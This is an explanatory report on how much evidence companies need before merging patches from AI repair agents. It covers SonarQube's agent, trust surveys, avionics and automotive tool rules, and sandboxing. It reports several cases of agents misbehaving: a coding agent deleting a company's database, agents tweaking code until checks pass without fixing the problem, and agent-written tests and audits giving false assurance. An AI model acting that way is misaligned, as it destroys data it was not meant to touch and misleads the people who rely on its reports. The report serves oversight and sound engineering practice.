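# Trust and Evidence Requirements for AI Agents That Repair Industrial Software

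## Repair agents for static-analysis findings and why their patches need evidence

Static analysis examines source code for defects or rule violations without running it. Many companies run it automatically on every proposed change, and the tools report more problems than developers have time to fix. Some companies now use repair agents to fix these problems. A repair agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its own steps, such as searching code, editing it and running tools. It produces a patch, which is a proposed change to the source code. A patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, so companies have to decide how much evidence to require before accepting it and who is responsible for it afterwards.

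### Findings, gates and merges

SonarQube, made by the company SonarSource, is a widely used analyser that covers more than 30 programming languages. Each problem it reports is a finding. (SonarSource calls it an "issue"; other vendors write "warning" or "alert".)

Static-analysis findings vary widely in severity. SonarQube has rules against printing log messages directly to standard output and against repeating the same text string, and breaking either does little harm by itself. Security vulnerabilities such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a web page run the attacker's script, are much more serious. To detect such a vulnerability, the analyser traces untrusted data from where it enters the program, through the calls that pass it along, to where it can do damage. The finding can then list the locations along that path.

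A static analyser doesn't run the program, so it has to approximate what the program would do, and some of its findings are false positives that report problems the code does not have. SonarQube classifies security findings that are quite likely to be false, and that a person has to review, as security hotspots. A developer who concludes that a finding is false can suppress it, which means marking it so that the tool stops reporting it, without changing the code's behaviour. If a repair agent can also suppress findings, it could hide a real problem without fixing it.

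Developers usually clear static-analysis findings by hand. *AutoCodeRover* (Mirchev, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2026), an industry paper from the software-engineering conference FSE, describes this workload from the vendor's side. A single scan may report hundreds of findings, and the hardest can each take a developer several hours. One client told Mirchev and colleagues that their agent had cut the client's estimated repair time by about 1,250 hours, or roughly 4%. If that percentage refers to the client's whole backlog, fixing it all would have taken about 31,000 hours, or around fifteen years of full-time work for one person.

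A finding can also block new work. To change the code, a developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes that other people can comment on before it is approved. This starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds, tests and scans each proposed change. SonarQube compares its scan results with a quality gate, a set of thresholds that a change must meet before it may be merged. A company might set the gate to fail if a change adds more than five security findings or any finding of the highest severity, or if the tests exercise less than 80% of the new code. When the gate fails, a comment on the pull request lists the reasons. The developer fixes the problems and CI runs again. The change is merged after the checks pass and a reviewer approves it.

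### From rule-based fixers to agents

Automatic fixing is older than language models. At Meta, Getafix learned fix patterns from engineers' past corrections, and SapFix generated fixes for crashes that automated testing had found. Sorald applied a hand-written code transformation for each SonarQube rule it covered.

A rule-based fixer makes the same change to the same code every time. An engineer can read a rule's transformation once, test it on some awkward cases, and then rely on it more or less wherever the rule applies. However, the fixer can't repair findings that don't match one of its patterns.

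Agents can attempt to fix findings for which nobody has written a repair pattern, including ones that need changes in several places. *Agentic AI Software Engineer* (Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a wrapper that uses one or more language models as its engine, calls software tools such as test runners and analysers, and makes its own plan for using them. The plan is not deterministic, so two runs on the same problem may differ. An engineer who inspects one of an agent's patches therefore does not learn much about the next one.

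Designers choose how much freedom an agent gets. General coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run terminal commands. AutoCodeRover, developed at the National University of Singapore, follows a fixed workflow and can take only specific actions, such as searching for a method in a class. SonarSource acquired it in early 2025 and turned it into the SonarQube Remediation Agent, which has been in open beta for enterprise customers since April 2026.

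### The SonarQube Remediation Agent in outline

The agent starts when a pull request fails its quality gate. The system first divides the findings into groups. Handling each finding in a separate run would waste effort, since neighbouring findings need the same surrounding code, while handling them all in one run would give the model many unrelated goals and it could lose track. A finding that spans several locations, like the cross-site scripting case, gets its own group. The system groups single-location findings together if they are in the same file, class or function.

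For each group of findings, the agent searches the codebase for relevant code, chooses where to make changes and generates a patch. SonarQube then scans the patched code. This scan is the agent's oracle, which is whatever decides whether a result is right, such as the expected output in a test. The patch goes forward if the file's syntax is intact, at least one finding in the group is gone and the scan shows no regression. A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it, but an analyser can detect only regressions that appear as new findings. A patch that makes a function return the wrong number can therefore pass these checks.

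Next, the system merges the groups' patches. If two patches conflict because they change the same lines, an agent rewrites the one that failed to apply. SonarQube then scans the merged result, and if findings remain or new ones have appeared, the system starts another round, up to a preset limit. At the end, a model writes an explanation for each hunk (a contiguous block of changed lines). The developer receives the patches either as suggested edits in the comments of the original pull request or as a new pull request, and only the author of the original pull request can commit them.

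Mirchev and colleagues demonstrate this on PDF.js, Mozilla's open-source PDF reader, with a pull request that adds a font parser. The agent worked through 15 groups of findings in 10 minutes. SonarQube's estimate for repairing the same findings by hand was 91 minutes. They count the difference as time saved, minus a couple of minutes for review, but do not report timing a review. Its length depends on how much the developer has to verify, and a developer who verified everything from scratch might save no time.

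### Plausible patches and correct patches

A plausible patch passes its pipeline's automatic checks. A correct patch solves the real problem and breaks nothing that should keep working. Every pipeline is meant to produce correct patches, but its checks can establish only that a patch is plausible.

Suppose a payment program looks up an account `a` and credits it. The lookup returns `null`, Java's value for "no object", if the account does not exist, and the analyser reports that the crediting line may crash. Here are the original line and two possible replacements:

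```java
a.credit(amount);                                             // original: a may be null
if (a != null) a.credit(amount);                              // plausible patch
if (a == null) throw new UnknownAccount(id); a.credit(amount); // correct patch
```

The plausible patch makes the finding disappear, and it also passes the project's tests if they use only accounts that exist. But the original line raised an error when a payment went to an unknown account, so the calling code could cancel the transfer. With the plausible patch, the program continues as if it had paid, and the money is missing. The last line still raises an error for an unknown account and gives that error a useful name.

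However, it is correct only if a payment to an unknown account should fail. In a program that replays old records, closed accounts are routine and should be skipped, so the middle line would be the correct patch. Nobody can tell from the code shown which kind of program this is.

### Why the demand for evidence grows with use

Roychoudhury and colleagues observe that people can often state the purpose of a whole system in a detailed prompt, but that the intent of its individual functions and methods has not been written down. This is normal for software. An analyser's rules do not supply this intent, because they describe what code in general should avoid rather than what a particular function is for.

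When a human colleague wrote the patch, the reviewer can ask them about it. Roychoudhury and colleagues think this is part of why people trust human code: there is someone to give feedback, someone with a reputation in the organisation, and someone to blame. They concede that this does not always hold, since developers leave. A language model can also answer questions, but an answer composed afterwards need not match whatever produced the patch. Reviewers cannot question the SonarQube Remediation Agent, because each run starts with no knowledge of earlier ones and the agent, for security reasons, does not read developers' comments, so they have only the patch and the explanation attached to it.

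Volume is another reason to require evidence. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, argue that people cannot feasibly inspect everything that agents generate, and that requiring them to would lead to overload and fatigue. This is a vision paper with no measurements, but survey results are consistent with their argument. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), professional developers reported that about 47% of their code from the previous month was written entirely by agents. The figure is rough, because JetBrains averaged the midpoints of answer ranges, and the shares for agent-written, assisted and manual code add up to 112%. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report on JetBrains' yearly survey, 58% of developers say they need to spend more time reviewing AI-generated code and other output. Amplifying's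 *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts 225.8 million commits and pull requests attributed to agents on public GitHub by 1 December 2026. That total mixes different units, including checkpoints that one product saves after every prompt, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

### Is trust what limits adoption?

Roychoudhury and colleagues argue that lack of trust is the main thing holding back AI software engineers. They say that language models already produce almost correct code easily, and that resistance comes more from developers who do not trust the result than from management. Their evidence is thin. They cite a Forbes column by the behavioural scientist Lindsay Kohler about generative AI at work in general, and present no data on programmers. Mirchev and colleagues, who include Roychoudhury, repeat the argument in 2026 and add that only 14% of developers used agents daily.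 That figure comes from the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which another 9% used them weekly.

That figure is out of date. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reported in May 2026 that 59% of respondents used agents at work at any frequency, up from 31% in the 2025 survey. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 people, reports that 68% of professional developers used them daily between May and July 2026, and 90% at least weekly. JetBrains sells such tools, and Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, as Our World in Data notes. Stack Overflow also reworded its question about AI use in 2026, so the difference between surveys can't be reliably read as growth. Still, the bias would have to be enormous for daily use to be anywhere near 14% today.

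Use also grew while trust was falling, which is hard to reconcile with the claim. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* (2025) reports that 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code, down from 43% a year earlier. The same survey found that more developers were using AI tools or planning to. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports a reversal, with 87% having some level of trust, up from 31% the year before. But the 87% includes everyone who trusts AI "for low-risk work tasks only", so it is hardly comparable with a figure for trust in accuracy.

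The largest group, 48.0%, trust the output when they can easily verify it. Only 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions.

Developers delegate work to AI along a similar line. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those developing with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, and 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. ITmedia's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* (2026), a Japanese report on JetBrains data, says that 54% of developers cannot yet leave debugging to AI, by their own account, down from 76% a year earlier, and that 43% are willing to leave code review to it completely.

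The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. Developers adopted agents without trusting them much, and their reservations now show in which tasks they delegate and what they check. These surveys cannot settle whether trust matters more than capability. A developer who does not let an agent debug may be too wary of a good tool or may have noticed that it debugs badly, and the survey answer would be the same in either case.

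### Calibrated trust

A company that deploys a repair agent should aim for calibrated trust, not simply more trust. Aleti and colleagues distinguish trust, a person's decision to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, the properties of the system that justify relying on it. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as the evidence of its reliability warrants. A developer over-relies on the agent by, for example, merging the middle line of the payment example because it passes the gate. Rewriting every patch by hand is under-reliance, and the company then pays for the agent but saves no time. The right degree of reliance also depends on who is relying on the agent and for what. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V and Sharma, 2026) builds this point into a framework.

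The false success rate of a check or reviewer is the share of wrong patches it accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct patches it rejects. Suppose a hypothetical check has a false success rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and it receives 100 patches, 20 of them wrong. It accepts 5 wrong patches and 72 correct ones, so about 6% of the accepted patches are wrong. If 60 of the 100 patches are wrong instead, because the agent is weaker or the findings are harder, the check accepts 15 wrong patches and 36 correct ones, so 29% of the accepted patches are wrong. The check's error rates are the same in both cases, but a developer who relies on its approval equally in both is over-relying on it in the second. To judge how far to trust an approval, a company needs the check's two error rates and an estimate of how often the agent is wrong on that kind of finding.

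## Deciding how much evidence a change needs

Before its repair agent opens the first pull request, a company should decide what evidence each kind of change needs. If it doesn't, the existing quality gate becomes the standard by default, and that gate would have accepted the payment patch that loses money. Applying the strictest rule to every change doesn't work either, because having a specialist review every deleted variable would take more time than the agent saves.

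### The trust-profile framework

Pranav V and Sharma break the decision down by how a company uses the agent. They ask whether a developer, another agent or an organisation relies on its output. For example, an agent that writes tests for a repair agent's patch relies on that agent's output, and it can copy the repair agent's misreading of the code into the tests without anyone noticing.

How much evidence a change needs depends partly on whether a person checks the agent's output before it takes effect and whether that output outlives the interaction that produced it. In assistive use a person checks the output, while in delegated use the agent acts alone, for example by committing its own patch. A draft that two agents pass back and forth may not outlive their interaction, but later developers and tools build on a merged patch for years. Since every merged patch persists, deployments of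 repair agents differ mainly in whether a person checks the patch first.

The answers help to pick out which of five properties most need evidence:

- **Functional adequacy:** the output does what the task requires.
- **Contextual groundedness:** it fits the project's actual code, interfaces and constraints.
- **Verifiability:** someone can check, test or explain it.
- **Stability:** the agent behaves consistently when the prompt, environment or code changes slightly.
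- **Failure impact:** how severe the agent's failures are, how easily people can detect them and how easily systems recover.

Pranav V and Sharma illustrate this with a single patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the developer mainly needs evidence that it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits the same patch without review, correctness still matters, but failure impact matters most, because nobody will notice a subtle mistake until it causes a failure in production. Stability also matters, since the same agent will make the next decision unsupervised. They suggest that an organisation whose agents merge their own changes ask for a way to roll back any change.

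The example assumes that a developer who reads a patch will catch its mistakes. Real reviewers miss some, so a company still needs the other evidence even when somebody reads the patch.

A sound check of a patch stays valid even if the agent would have written a different patch on another run, because the patch under review is fixed text. Pranav V and Sharma, however, see little value in checking a single run, because an agent's runs can differ. Stability across runs becomes important when a company uses the agent's past patches as a reason to check its next one less.

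Pranav V and Sharma acknowledge that their framework is conceptual, and they have not tested it. It also leaves a lot to judgement. In their worked example, a developer and an organisation delegate work to the same group of agents. Failure impact is a priority for both, but Pranav V and Sharma add verifiability for the developer and stability for the organisation without giving a rule for either choice.

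### Whether agents' patches need more evidence than people's

In January 2025, 28 researchers met for four days in Shonan, Japan, to discuss when people can start to trust automatically generated code. The meeting's report, *Trusted Automated Programming* (Păsăreanu, Roychoudhury and Singla, 2025), lists questions about what evidence is acceptable for integrating a language model's code into a project, whether the criteria are likely to be stricter for generated code than for human-written code, and whether code from smaller models would need stricter checks. It records no answer to any of these questions.

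According to a summary of Jooyong Yi's talk on repairing security vulnerabilities, most automatic techniques supply a patch with little or no evidence that it is correct. Maintainers then can't make an informed decision, and they may delay the patch or never apply it. Evidence can therefore speed up a merge as well as delay it.

The case for requiring more evidence from an agent than from a developer starts with error rates. If an agent is wrong more often than the company's developers on some kind of finding, the same checks let through more wrong patches from the agent. An agent also tends to keep changing the code until the checks pass, which makes a clean scan weaker evidence, because some of those changes will have satisfied the analyser without solving the problem. Developers do this too, but an agent can do it dozens of times an hour. Questioning an agent about its patch is also less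 useful than questioning a colleague.

TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently* argues that every change should go through the same testing, security checks, review and approval, whether a person or an agent wrote it. The opinion piece is by the vice-president of product at Gearset, a software company that has built its own agent. He does not assume that a change is correct because an experienced engineer wrote it, and he sees no reason to treat an agent differently. He adds that people in a hurry also write bad code.

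There are practical reasons to require the same evidence for a change whether a human or an agent wrote it. Developers edit agents' patches and agents edit developers' code, so a rule based on authorship would have to define who wrote a file that both have changed. If human changes need less evidence, people have a reason to submit an agent's work as their own. Most checks worth adding for agents would also catch human mistakes.

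However, the piece offers no data on how often either kind of author is wrong. It also recommends that agents earn responsibility gradually, as new employees do, which means an author's record should affect how much freedom they get.

Those who want one review process for all changes use "the same standard" to mean the same checks, while those who want stricter checks for agents use it to mean the same risk after the checks. The same checks leave the same risk only if agents and people make the same kinds of mistakes equally often.

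### A comparison of agent-written and human-written programs

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, compared the two directly. They had agents rewrite ten standard Linux utilities in C, including the `grep` search tool, the `dash` shell and the `make` build tool. The agents ran in Claude Code on the Opus 4.8 model and worked from the published manuals. They could not read or run the originals, although the model may have seen the originals' code in training. The larger programs were 9,000 to 20,000 lines long.

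The agents followed a fixed workflow. They turned the manual into a checklist and a set of tests, designed the program, and then wrote it one checklist item at a time. Fresh agents audited the result, first against the manual and then for security defects. A human operator settled ambiguities.

Shafique and colleagues then tested both versions of each program with fuzzing, feeding the program large amounts of random or mutated input and watching for crashes and hangs. One method used 4,280 test cases and about 12 GB of data. The other, AFL++, tracks which parts of the program each input reaches and uses that to choose which inputs to mutate further.

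They found 19 failures in the human versions (15 crashes and 4 hangs) and 5 in the agents' versions (2 crashes and 3 hangs). These totals understate how well the agents did, because four of their five failures also occurred in the human versions. Three of those four occurred because both versions used the same faulty libraries. The only failure unique to the agents' versions was a slow algorithm in the indexing tool `ptx`, which took over ten minutes on a 2.6 MB file.

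This result is strong evidence against the view that agents' code is inherently less reliable. But fuzzing doesn't test whether a program gives the right answer. One improvement in the fuzzing results is a crash that the agents' file-transfer program avoided because it never set a character encoding. That omission also makes the program silently discard accented letters that a user types at its prompt.

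The agents' own evidence was also poor. In the file viewer `less`, the program accepted and stored eleven command-line options but never used them. This went undetected through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. `make` passed all of the agents' tests and more than 20 audits even though it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and adding the missing features took about another week. They concluded that verification was the limiting factor for large programs, and that confidence depended on evidence independent of the agent that wrote the code.

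In the study, experienced researchers supervised agents as they wrote whole programs from good manuals. A repair agent usually has no manual for the function it is changing. The closest the study came to repair was when the agents fixed their own code, and they often broke working features when they did. One audit of `grep` reported that the program should reject a negative limit on matching lines, though the manual says that a negative limit means no limit. An agent made the change, and the next audit had to undo it.

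For changes to existing code, Shafique and colleagues cite the SecureVibeBench benchmark, in which the best agent added a feature both correctly and securely only 23.8% of the time. The benchmark reconstructs situations in which vulnerabilities entered real projects. The human developers presumably got many of these wrong too, so the result does not show that agents are worse than people.

A company can act on these results while keeping one gate for all changes. It can base the required evidence on what a wrong change would do, regardless of who wrote it, and not count the author's tests or progress reports until someone else has checked them. In practice, agents' changes will need more of this checking because agents write more of their own tests. The company can also require less evidence for a given kind of finding if an agent's measured error rate on it is low.

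### Three findings and the evidence they need

A company can sort changes into tiers using the three parts of Pranav V and Sharma's definition of failure impact: severity, detectability and recovery. For a patch, recovery mostly means reversibility, or how completely the company can undo the change. The table applies these criteria to three findings. The tiers are illustrative, and no study has tested them.

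| Finding | Severity if the patch is wrong | Detectability | Reversibility | Evidence required before merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused private field in an internal tool | Low: colleagues lose the use of a tool for a while | High: the build fails or a user complains | High: revert the commit | Clean build and scan, existing tests pass, a text search finds no other use of the field's name |
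| Public field in a published library | Medium to high: other companies' programs stop working | Low before release: the affected code is elsewhere | Low: users have already installed the release | All of the above, a comparison of the old and new public interfaces, builds of known dependent projects, a maintainer's approval of the interface change |
| Injection flaw in payment code | Very high: theft of money or data | Very low: an open hole has no symptoms | Very low: nobody can take back stolen data | Clean build and scan, existing tests pass, an attack test that succeeds on the old code and fails on the new, tests of legitimate payments, a search for the same flaw elsewhere, review by a security specialist, a rollback plan |

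Removing an unused private field is among the safest changes an agent can make. Other classes can't normally use the field, so a successful build rules out most mistakes. The build can miss code that looks up fields by name while the program runs, as some tools do when they save an object to a file. The text search is meant to catch such code. A company could reasonably let an agent merge this kind of patch on its own.

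An analyser would probably give the public field the same severity label, since both findings concern tidiness. The usual fix is to make the field private and provide methods for reading and changing it. This change can be correct within the library and pass all its tests, yet break every outside program that used the field directly. The tier therefore has to depend on what the patch could do, and the finding's severity label is a poor guide to that. A maintainer might hold the change for the next major version or leave the field public. A person should make any decision to suppress the finding and record the reason.

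The payment code builds a database query by pasting in text that a customer typed, so an attacker can type text that changes the query. A patch might block one form of the attack and leave others open. It might also block honest customers, for example by rejecting an apostrophe in a surname, so the table includes tests of legitimate payments. The requirement to search for similar flaws also comes from experience. When the agents in Shafique and colleagues' study fixed a resource leak in `less`, the next audit found three more paths with the same leak, and a later audit found another.

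This finding carries a risk that the others don't, because the flaw stays open while the company gathers evidence. The company should prepare the attack test and name the reviewer in advance, and it may want to switch off the affected feature in the meantime.

A rough calculation helps with cases that fall between the rows. Suppose that a share *p* of the patches that passed the existing checks are wrong, and that a further check would catch a share *c* of those. If merging a wrong patch costs *L* hours and the further check takes *k* hours per patch, the check is worth running when

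*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

In the earlier hypothetical example, 5 of 77 accepted patches were wrong when the agent did well and 15 of 51 when it did badly. If a review takes one hour and catches half of the wrong patches, it is worth doing when a wrong merge loses more than about 31 hours with the better agent, or about 7 hours with the worse one. A broken library release could easily exceed both thresholds, while reverting the deletion of a private field takes less time than either. The formula leaves out correct patches that the review rejects, and it is of little use for the payment flaw, where *L* could be almost anything.

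Large companies can also estimate risk from their own records. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that, at the Shonan meeting, Rui Abreu described models for software at Meta's scale that learn from past changes and predict which new ones will cause an outage. The company can then hold back only the riskiest changes. According to their summary, which gives no figures, the models caught a significant share of outages while holding back relatively few changes. Such a model learns only from failures that somebody noticed, so it would be poor at flagging a patch that loses payments without anyone noticing.

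### Tool qualification in avionics

In some industries, regulators and standards bodies have already set tiers of this kind. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, software gets a level from A, the most critical, down to D, according to how severe the consequences of a failure would be. The American body RTCA publishes the standard, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same standard as ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator that the FAA lists as active, accepts the standard as one way to show compliance, though not the only way. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* is the European equivalent.

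A companion standard, DO-330, covers tool qualification, which means gathering enough evidence about a tool that a certification authority will accept its results for a specific airborne system. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody independently verifies its output. Aerospace projects can therefore use an unqualified compiler, because system and software testing verifies what it produces. The paper comes from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, and is informational rather than official guidance.

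Where qualification is necessary, the amount of work depends on what the tool could do wrong. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), and TQL-1 is the most demanding. The FAA circular matches them to software levels as follows:

| What the unverified tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
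| Miss an error, when the team uses its result to cut back other processes | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no such cutback | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool has to meet 14, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. At TQL-5, the applicant doesn't have to show how the tool was developed.

Nobody wrote these rules with repair agents in mind, but it is fairly clear how they apply. The agent writes code that ends up on the aircraft, so it belongs in the top row. If engineers verify its patches as fully as the standard requires for any other code, the agent needs no qualification. If the company skips that verification for level A software because the agent has a good record, the agent needs qualification at TQL-1, which requires evidence about how its makers developed it. A company that rents a commercial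 language model probably could not supply that evidence.

An agent that dismisses findings as false positives belongs in one of the lower rows, because it could miss an error. The analyser that rescans the patch also belongs there if its clean result replaces a human check.

Pothon explains in *Dissimilar tools* that output can be verified through a combination of reviews, analyses and other tools, but together they must satisfy every objective that applies to it. A passing build and a clean scan would fall well short of that. Even mathematical proof is only part of what certification requires. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), which describes a system for verifying AI-generated safety-critical code, treats its results as evidence toward an assurance case. It lists independence, tool qualification and validation of the requirements among the things certification would still require.

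Avionics also has a procedure for deciding how much evidence a single change needs. When a company modifies approved software, the FAA asks it to do a change impact analysis. The company works out how far the modification extends, what it affects and what verification will show that the software still does its job, then does that verification. A team outside aviation could use this procedure for its highest tier.

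Qualification also applies to a particular version of a tool. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that proves properties of software, warns that any release that changes the tool's capabilities may require requalification. Language models change often, and a vendor can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name. AdaCore's *Abstract Interpretation vs Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that companies can qualify static analysers for high-integrity work, but should use a language model only as one input among others. AdaCore has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells development tools for such software, but its reasoning is sound, because qualification depends on knowing how a tool fails, and a language model's failures are hard to predict.

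### Tool confidence in cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, reaches a similar result by a different procedure, which Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* summarises. The company first rates the tool's impact. A tool gets TI1 if the company can argue that its malfunction could not introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The company then rates its confidence that it would prevent or detect the tool's errors as TD1 (high), TD2 (medium) or TD3 (everything else).

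The two ratings together determine a tool confidence level, or TCL. Tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need qualification, but tools at TCL1 do not. This scale is easy to confuse with the avionics one, which runs in the opposite direction, with TQL-1 requiring the most evidence about a tool.

A repair agent is TI2 because it can introduce errors, but it could still get TCL1 if there is high confidence that those errors will be detected. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* gives this combination as an example of TCL1. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level* adds that the user's existing processes can provide this detection. So in cars, too, good independent checking can remove the need to qualify the agent.

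Under the car rules, a company that claims TD1 has to argue that its review and tests will very probably catch the agent's mistakes. Reviewing every patch isn't enough by itself. The natural evidence is the false success rate of those checks. If the checks accept a quarter of wrong patches, "high confidence" is hard to defend. The rating also depends on how a particular project uses the tool, as Semiconductor Engineering notes, so an agent vendor can't determine it once for all its customers.

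DO-178C and DO-330 date from 2011 and the current edition of ISO 26262 from 2018, before language-model agents existed, so neither set of rules addresses them specifically. An analysis of how a tool might fail could then be expected to hold until the tool's next release. That expectation is wrong for an agent whose runs differ, and the rules do not specify how many runs would be enough to characterise it. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that some niche industries have generated code from formal models for decades, but that wide use of code generated from ordinary language has no precedent. For now, verifying each patch is simpler for a company in either industry because it avoids having to qualify the agent.

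### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) applies to far more companies, because it covers most hardware and software products with a digital connection sold in the EU. It requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay, test and review their products' security regularly, and provide security updates, free in most cases. These duties last for a support period that is normally at least five years. Once an update is available, the manufacturer must also publish information about the vulnerability it fixes.

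A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. In the text the EU adopted in 2024, these reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most other duties from 11 December 2027.

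The Act sets no separate standard of evidence for patches from a language-model agent, and the manufacturer has the same duties whoever or whatever wrote the patch. The manufacturer therefore has to work both quickly and carefully, which is easier if it decides what evidence a patch needs before a vulnerability appears.

Under the Act, manufacturers should also deliver security updates separately from new functionality where technically feasible. A repair agent should put security fixes in their own pull requests, because combining an injection fix with a dozen tidying changes makes the fix slower to review and harder to ship alone.

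## Limiting what the agent can do and monitoring it

Evidence about a patch can't prevent damage that a repair agent does before the patch exists. The agent can do such damage because it reads private code and changes files using credentials that the company has given it. Mirchev and colleagues cite a PCMag report about a Replit coding agent that deleted another company's database. A repair agent doesn't need a live database, so the simplest defence against that accident is to give it no access to one.

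### General and confined agents

Claude Code is a general agent. According to Anthropic, it can edit files, run tests and execute commands, so it can attempt almost anything a developer does in a terminal.

In the SonarQube Remediation Agent, which left beta on 30 June 2026, the model can only send requests for the surrounding software to carry out, and it cannot enter commands of its own. For example, when the model requests a method in a class, the software looks up the name in an index of the parsed code and returns the matching text.

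Limiting the agent to a fixed set of actions makes it easier to audit, because a security team can work out the worst result of each one. The worst result of a method search, for example, is mostly wasted time and money. Nobody can do this for a terminal, where one command can delete a directory or upload it somewhere.

A confined agent is still not fully predictable. Mirchev and colleagues observed that the agent's path varied substantially with the underlying model, and that it sometimes searched for more rounds with Anthropic's Claude than with OpenAI's GPT. The fixed workflow limits the kinds of action the agent can take, but the model decides which code to read and what to write.

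The case for a general agent is that some repairs require steps no designer foresaw. In *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark built from real projects, an agent must fix a vulnerable dependency while keeping the build and the tests passing. The new version of a library may rename a function that the project calls. An agent with a terminal can run the build, read the compiler's error message, correct the call and try again. The Sonar agent can now upgrade a dependency to the version that SonarQube's analysis suggests, but Mirchev and colleagues describe no build inside its repair loop. If the upgrade breaks the project, the failure will probably show up only when CI runs on the pull request.

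Some problems also lie partly outside the code. In a walkthrough by Sonar, one finding was a leaked password in a test file, with instructions to revoke and change it. The agent replaced the password with a placeholder, which cleared the finding. If the password had been in use somewhere, a person would still have had to revoke it. A general agent could revoke it only if the company gave it access to the system the password opens, and such access makes serious accidents possible.

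| | SonarQube Remediation Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a run | A failed quality gate, a schedule, or findings that a developer assigns | A prompt from a person or a script |
| What the model can do | Search the code, choose locations, write edits | Edit files, run shell commands, fetch web pages |
| When the build and tests run | In the customer's CI, after the agent delivers its patch | Whenever the agent runs them |
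| New packages | The agent's software discards patches that import them | The agent can install them if its permissions and network access allow it |
| Who sets most of the limits | SonarSource | The company using it |

A company that chooses a general agent has to limit it itself. By contrast, SonarSource's current documentation, *Remediation Agent*, describes its product as "not a general-purpose coding assistant", and a customer's main decision is which repositories and findings it may work on.

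Mirchev and colleagues say the confined design earned more trust and made it possible to deploy the agent in production. Their evidence is that client companies accept its patches. They did not run a general agent on the same findings, so their work does not show how many accidents the confinement prevented or how many repairs it ruled out. They cite Passerine, an agent tested at Google, to show that a minimal agent can fix many real problems in Google's code.

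A confined agent can also test its repairs. The original AutoCodeRover, for example, is confined but writes a test that reproduces the bug and runs it on the patched program. A company building its own agent could add "build the project" and "run the tests" to the list of allowed actions without giving the agent a terminal. A confined agent loses little capability on findings that need only a local edit, and the company could keep the general agent for repairs that need experiments.

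### The sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the software inside it can reach. It protects against harmful actions the agent takes during a run, whether by mistake or because something misled it. The Sonar agent works on a copy of the repository inside its sandbox, and each patch is rescanned there too.

*VulnBump* gives a more concrete specification, modelled on the sandbox that another product, Evo Remediation Agent, uses in production. The agent runs in a container with 24 GB of memory, as a user without administrator rights, and can write only to the repository and a scratch directory. The researchers ran Claude Code there with no permission prompts, relying on the container to limit it.

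The main drawback is the setup work. According to Sonar's *Agentic capabilities*, customers who run SonarQube on their own servers have to deploy the agent in separate containers, along with shared storage and a program that coordinates the agents. The agent also needs outbound connections to the model provider and the code host. Sonar reports that unresolved proxy settings are the most common cause of a failed setup.

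Customers may also expect more privacy than a sandbox gives, because the agent sends code to the model provider even when everything else runs on the customer's own machines. The patch is meant to leave the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't protect against a bad patch that somebody later merges.

### The import guard

Language models sometimes write code that imports a nonexistent package. The build then fails or, if somebody has published malicious code under that name, the project downloads it. The Sonar agent's import guard discards any patch that uses a non-standard library or an unknown import.

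The guard has a deliberately high false alarm rate. Mirchev and colleagues call it conservative and say that most SonarQube findings need no new import. The exceptions they list are some security rules, warnings about outdated functions, and patches in which the model tries to import a helper function or class. They do not report how many patches the guard discards or how many of those were correct.

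The guard could also steer the agent towards a worse patch. The usual fix for a log message printed to standard output is to call a logging library instead. Mirchev and colleagues show such a fix but assume that the file already has a logger. If the file has none, the guard may discard a patch that imports the library the rest of the project uses. It would accept a patch that uses Java's built-in logger, which would leave the project with two logging systems.

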